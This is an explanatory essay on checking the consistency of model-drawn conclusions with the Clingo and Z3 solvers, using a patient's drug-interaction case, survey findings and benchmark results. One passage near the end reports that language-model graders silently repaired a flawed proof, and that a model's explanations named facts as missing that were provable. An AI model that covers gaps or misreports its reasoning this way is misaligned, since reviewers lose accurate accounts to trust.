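Sometimes there is no single right translation to look for. In a survey of the field, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) discuss the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A translator could choose any of these predicates:

| Predicate | What it can express | What it leaves out |
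|---|---|---|
| `passed_some_exam(S)` | Whether a student passed anything | Which exam it was |
| `passed(S, E)` | Which exams a student passed | The grade |
| `grade(S, E, G)` | The grade in each exam | Nothing here, but it needs a rule for which grades are passes |

All three can represent the sentence correctly. The best choice depends on the rest of the argument. If another sentence mentions grades, only the last predicate works. A comparison of formulas that ignores this will count two good translations as a disagreement.

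Other sentences have more than one meaning even when the predicates are fixed. In the audit, people found several defensible readings for 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of those in MALLS. "Ana must not take ibuprofen and aspirin" could forbid the combination:

```
:- takes(ana, ibuprofen), takes(ana, aspirin).
```

It could also forbid each drug:

```
:- takes(ana, ibuprofen).
:- takes(ana, aspirin).
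```

A checker can run both versions. If Ana takes neither drug, both constraints hold and the ambiguity doesn't matter. If the model recommends ibuprofen alone, the advice passes under only one reading, so the system should ask whoever wrote the sentence what they meant.

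## What a passed or failed check is worth

### What the solver guarantees

Clingo's verdict is correct for the program it is given, even if that program misrepresents everything about Ana. If clingo reports SATISFIABLE, anyone can confirm the answer set it prints by building the reduct. UNSATISFIABLE means that the program has no answer set.

*Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 121 works, stresses that a solver's guarantee covers the formula, not the sentence a person wrote. If the sentence is mistranslated into the formula and nobody notices, the result is what the review calls a "confidently wrong certificate". Kekatos and colleagues consider this worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

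For Clingo's verdict to apply to the original argument, several other things must be true:

- The graph is correct and up to date, and the query returned every relevant fact.
- The translation keeps the meaning of the facts, the premises and the conclusion.
- The rules are right for the subject and include the exceptions that matter.
- Wherever a rule uses default negation, a missing statement really is false.
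- The checker tested the premises alone first, looked for the conclusion in every answer set, and let each run finish.

Models can learn to check whether premises conflict. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a small model working with the Z3 solver does this when Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for both a hypothesis and its negation.

A pass depends on the whole list of interactions, because one missing interaction can cause a false pass. An alarm depends mostly on the statements in the conflict set. If Ana takes warfarin and warfarin interacts with ibuprofen, other gaps in the query results hardly matter, unless an exception is missing. A pharmacist can verify those two facts in a minute, but checking that the list is complete takes longer.

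A system can at least state what it searched. Kekatos and colleagues suggest guaranteeing that the system considered every qualifying document in a named set of sources up to a given time. For Ana, that could be every prescription in the hospital's records up to this morning. The doctor would then know that the pass doesn't cover tablets Ana bought at a supermarket.

### How errors add up

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the query returns the right facts 95% of the time, the translation of the facts is right 90% of the time, and the rules are right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is

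$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$$

Nearly one check in four therefore contains an error. Real errors may not be independent, since a confusing letter can cause several at once. Without assuming independence, the share of checks with all three parts right ranges from 75%, if errors never coincide, to 90%, if they coincide as often as possible.

A wrong program can still give the right answer, as the audit of FOLIO showed, so the 77% is not the accuracy of the verdict. But a right answer reached this way is a poor basis for trust, because the same program may fail on the next patient.

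The figure for the rules can easily fall to 90%, because ten rules that each have an independent 99% chance of being right have only about a 90% chance of all being right. If a pharmacist reviews the rules and removes every error, the overall figure rises from 77% to 86%.

### How many alarms are right

A second invented example shows what the user of a checker would experience. A model draws 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are inconsistent with the records. The check catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the others:

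| | Inconsistent | Consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 alarms, 64% are correct. Of the 875 conclusions that pass, 2.3% are still inconsistent, compared with 10% of all conclusions before the check. That is a large improvement, but if a system automatically withdrew every flagged conclusion, more than a third of those withdrawn would be good advice.

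The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common inconsistencies are. If p is the share of conclusions that are inconsistent, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of consistent conclusions that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

In the example, p is 10%, s is 80% and f is 5%. Suppose a better model draws only 10 inconsistent conclusions in 1,000, while the checker stays the same. The checker then catches 8 of these and wrongly flags about 50 consistent conclusions, so only 14% of its alarms are right. As models improve, users will see fewer useful alarms and may start to ignore them all.

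Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, when they looked for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. Its 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, very few of which conflict. A checker that wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand would raise about 80 false alarms.

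The checker was Claude Opus 5, without a solver. When given groups of related rules and asked only to find inconsistencies, it reported 221, and two human reviewers confirmed 3 of them. In another version, the model had to describe a situation where both rules apply, explain why no response can satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. It then reported 13, and the reviewers confirmed 5. In one of these, the document requires the assistant to disclose any content it omits for legal reasons, but a local law might forbid it to mention the omission.

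Requiring evidence raised the share of correct reports from 1.4% to 38.5%. Xie and colleagues couldn't measure how many real conflicts either version missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Conclusions that are sound but misleading

A correct pass can still leave a reader with a false belief, which is why Chan and colleagues consider logical soundness an unreliable criterion for fact-checking. Besides the example with "or", they give several others that all follow from the premise that tariffs for France will go up 10%:

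| Sentence that follows logically | What people tend to infer |
|---|---|
| If interest rates do not fall, French tariffs will go up 10%. | If interest rates fall, the tariffs will not go up. |
| French tariffs will go up 10%, and French tariffs will go up 10%. | The tariffs will go up twice. |
| It is possible that French tariffs will go up 10%. | It is also possible that they will not. |

The same problem could harm Ana. Suppose the program permits paracetamol and blocks ibuprofen, and the model concludes that she may take ibuprofen or paracetamol. A literal translation would be:

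```
conclusion :- may_take(ana, ibuprofen).
conclusion :- may_take(ana, paracetamol).
:- not conclusion.
```

The permission for paracetamol is enough to derive `conclusion`, so the advice passes. Ana, however, will understand that she can choose either drug.

Chan and colleagues propose a new role for language models, called "claim expansion". A model lists what readers are likely to infer from a claim, formal logic tests each inference, and the claim's score is based on the share that pass. For Ana's advice, the model would list "Ana may take ibuprofen" as one inference, and the solver would reject it. A safety check should treat one such failure as decisive, because a dangerous inference among nine harmless ones would still leave a score of 90%. Chan and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that a model may invent irrelevant inferences.

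They also argue that developers should not train models for this role to conform strictly to logic, since that could make the models worse at judging how people read a sentence.

The best reply to Chan and colleagues' criticism is that a consistency check is only one test among several. They anticipate this reply and object that if a claim must be logically sound and also pass a second test, the system will reject reasonable claims that don't strictly follow. For example, people who hear that the US central bank may raise interest rates accept that it may also leave them unchanged, but the second statement does not follow from the first.

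This objection applies to a checker that rejects everything it cannot derive. A checker can instead add the conclusion as a fact and reject it only if a contradiction follows, so the statement about interest rates would pass. A separate test can check for misleading wording. Both tests are necessary, because a solver cannot predict what readers will infer, and a test for misleading wording will not detect a drug interaction.

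Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit, since fact-checkers also have to catch claims that are technically true but misleading. They think it matters less for arithmetic. VeriFin, a system that uses an SMT solver to compare financial claims with companies' filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. However, a checker that rejected everything would match VeriFin's figure, because it covers only incorrect claims.

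### Does a strong model still need a solver?

In 2025 there was a clear case for leaving the logic to a solver. The researchers behind *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* built a benchmark named ASPBench, unrelated to ASP-Bench, and gave 14 models the solver's work. The first three rows below average the results for programs in formal notation and in plain English:

| Task | Average of 14 models | Best model |
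|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true, false or unknown? (F1) | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Is this set of statements an answer set? (F1) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Compute an answer set | 23.2% | 62% |
| Compute an answer set for a real-world program | 8.6% | 26.4% |

The models were poor at noticing omissions. When the researchers deleted one statement from a correct answer set, the models accepted the incomplete set 39% of the time. In Ana's case, the missing statement could be the contraindication. These scores date from mid-2025, and much stronger models have since appeared.

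*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests whether eight models can tell if a Prolog program proves a given statement. The programs contained no negation, and each proof followed a single path without dead ends. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, fell to 67% accuracy when the chain of rules was 20 steps deep, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the others scored close to 50% beyond 10 steps. An ordinary Prolog system took half a second on the largest programs.

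Ana's contraindication follows from a single rule, so the depth of the proof is not a problem, but the length of the program could be. On two-step proofs, four open models were right about 99% of the time when the program had about 200 tokens and 83% of the time when it had about 2,600. A full medical record can be much longer.

The models in that study increasingly answered "unprovable" as the problems got harder. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found a similar tendency in 12 models that had to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Most leaned towards "satisfiable", and even GPT-5, the best of them, got worse as the formulas grew. Both habits make a consistency checker miss conflicts, as when a model accepts the ibuprofen because it failed to prove the contraindication.

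Ordinary accuracy can hide this tendency, because a model that calls every formula satisfiable scores well when most formulas are satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues therefore used pairs of nearly identical formulas, of which only one was satisfiable, and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. Developers could test a consistency checker the same way, by giving it Ana's records with and without the warfarin.

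*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models are good at spotting small, local inconsistencies but struggle when a contradiction emerges only from many constraints together. Arguments with objections and exceptions are also difficult. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) used ASPIC+ to generate 1,440 problems, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45.0% of them, including 57.5% of the simplest third and 35.0% of the most complex third. Half of the tasks require changing an argument rather than judging it, so these scores probably understate how well the model would do as a checker.

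There is also evidence that formal tools matter less as models improve. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system for checking computer programs. Its symbolic step helped Llama 3.1 8B solve 36 more of 323 problems but did not help GPT-OSS 120B, which found the same facts by itself.

A solver changes the type of errors as well as their number. In Wang and colleagues' study of nondisclosure agreements, GPT-OSS 120B reported a nonexistent contradiction in 8.5% of all examples when it read the clauses directly, but in only 0.5% when Z3 evaluated the model's formulas. Missed contradictions, however, rose from 1.5% to 7.3%, most likely because the formulas left out something the conflict depended on. The other four models also raised fewer false alarms and missed more contradictions with Z3.

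In drug safety, a missed conflict is worse than a false alarm, so running both checks would make sense. A language model could read the records directly while Clingo tests the formal version, and a pharmacist could review any case either one flags.

None of these studies compared a Clingo checker with a leading model from late 2026 on the same arguments, so we don't know how much accuracy a solver would still add. In a case as short as Ana's, a current model given both facts about warfarin would probably detect the interaction, so most of the benefit would come from retrieving those facts.

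### Cost, repeatability and explanations

Besides accuracy, cost is a reason to use a solver. Running one costs almost nothing, whereas the better version of Xie and colleagues' model-based check cost \$55.62 for one document, or \$11.12 per confirmed inconsistency. But a solver needs a program, and most of the expense of a solver-based check comes from using a language model to write it, as with SymbolLKG.

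The savings are therefore greatest when a system reuses its rules. *ReaComp* (2026) turned the reasoning of language models into reusable solvers for program-writing tasks. On hard tasks, these solvers matched or beat frontier models without further calls to a model.

Clingo also gives the same verdict every time it receives the same program. Language models are less predictable, even on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 groups of four similar questions that most people can answer. They estimated how often a model would get a whole group right if it answered each question four times:

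| Model | Single attempts correct | Groups with all 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

These figures probably overstate how unreliable a text-based consistency check would be. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On questions without images, the nine best models got every attempt right in 83% to 97% of the groups.

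A pipeline that uses Clingo may not be repeatable, even though Clingo itself is. If a language model translates the same letter twice, it may write two different programs, and Clingo may then return different verdicts. The result is repeatable only if the rules are fixed and ordinary software converts the facts.

The conflict set may be the solver's most lasting advantage. A language model can also explain its verdict, but the explanation may be wrong even when the verdict is right. On the deepest Prolog problems, GPT-5.5 correctly identified 84 statements as unprovable. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that its explanation named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others, it listed facts as missing that the program could prove.

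Models that judge an argument may also repair it without mentioning the repair. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of a proof that omits a rule one of its steps needs. The language models grading it accepted the step, but a formal verifier rejected it.

Anyone can test a conflict set by dropping one of its assumptions and running Clingo again. Kekatos and colleagues warn that the conflict may come from the translation rather than the evidence, but even then the set narrows down where to look for the mistake. They point out that standard fact-checking benchmarks don't measure this, because a system that derives its verdict scores the same as one that guesses the same label.

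Formal checking is still useful in mathematics, even with the strongest models. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as an example of what AI can now help achieve. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a formal statement expresses the theorem they mean. But a doctor's letter about Ana has no agreed formal version, so somebody still has to compare the program with the letter.
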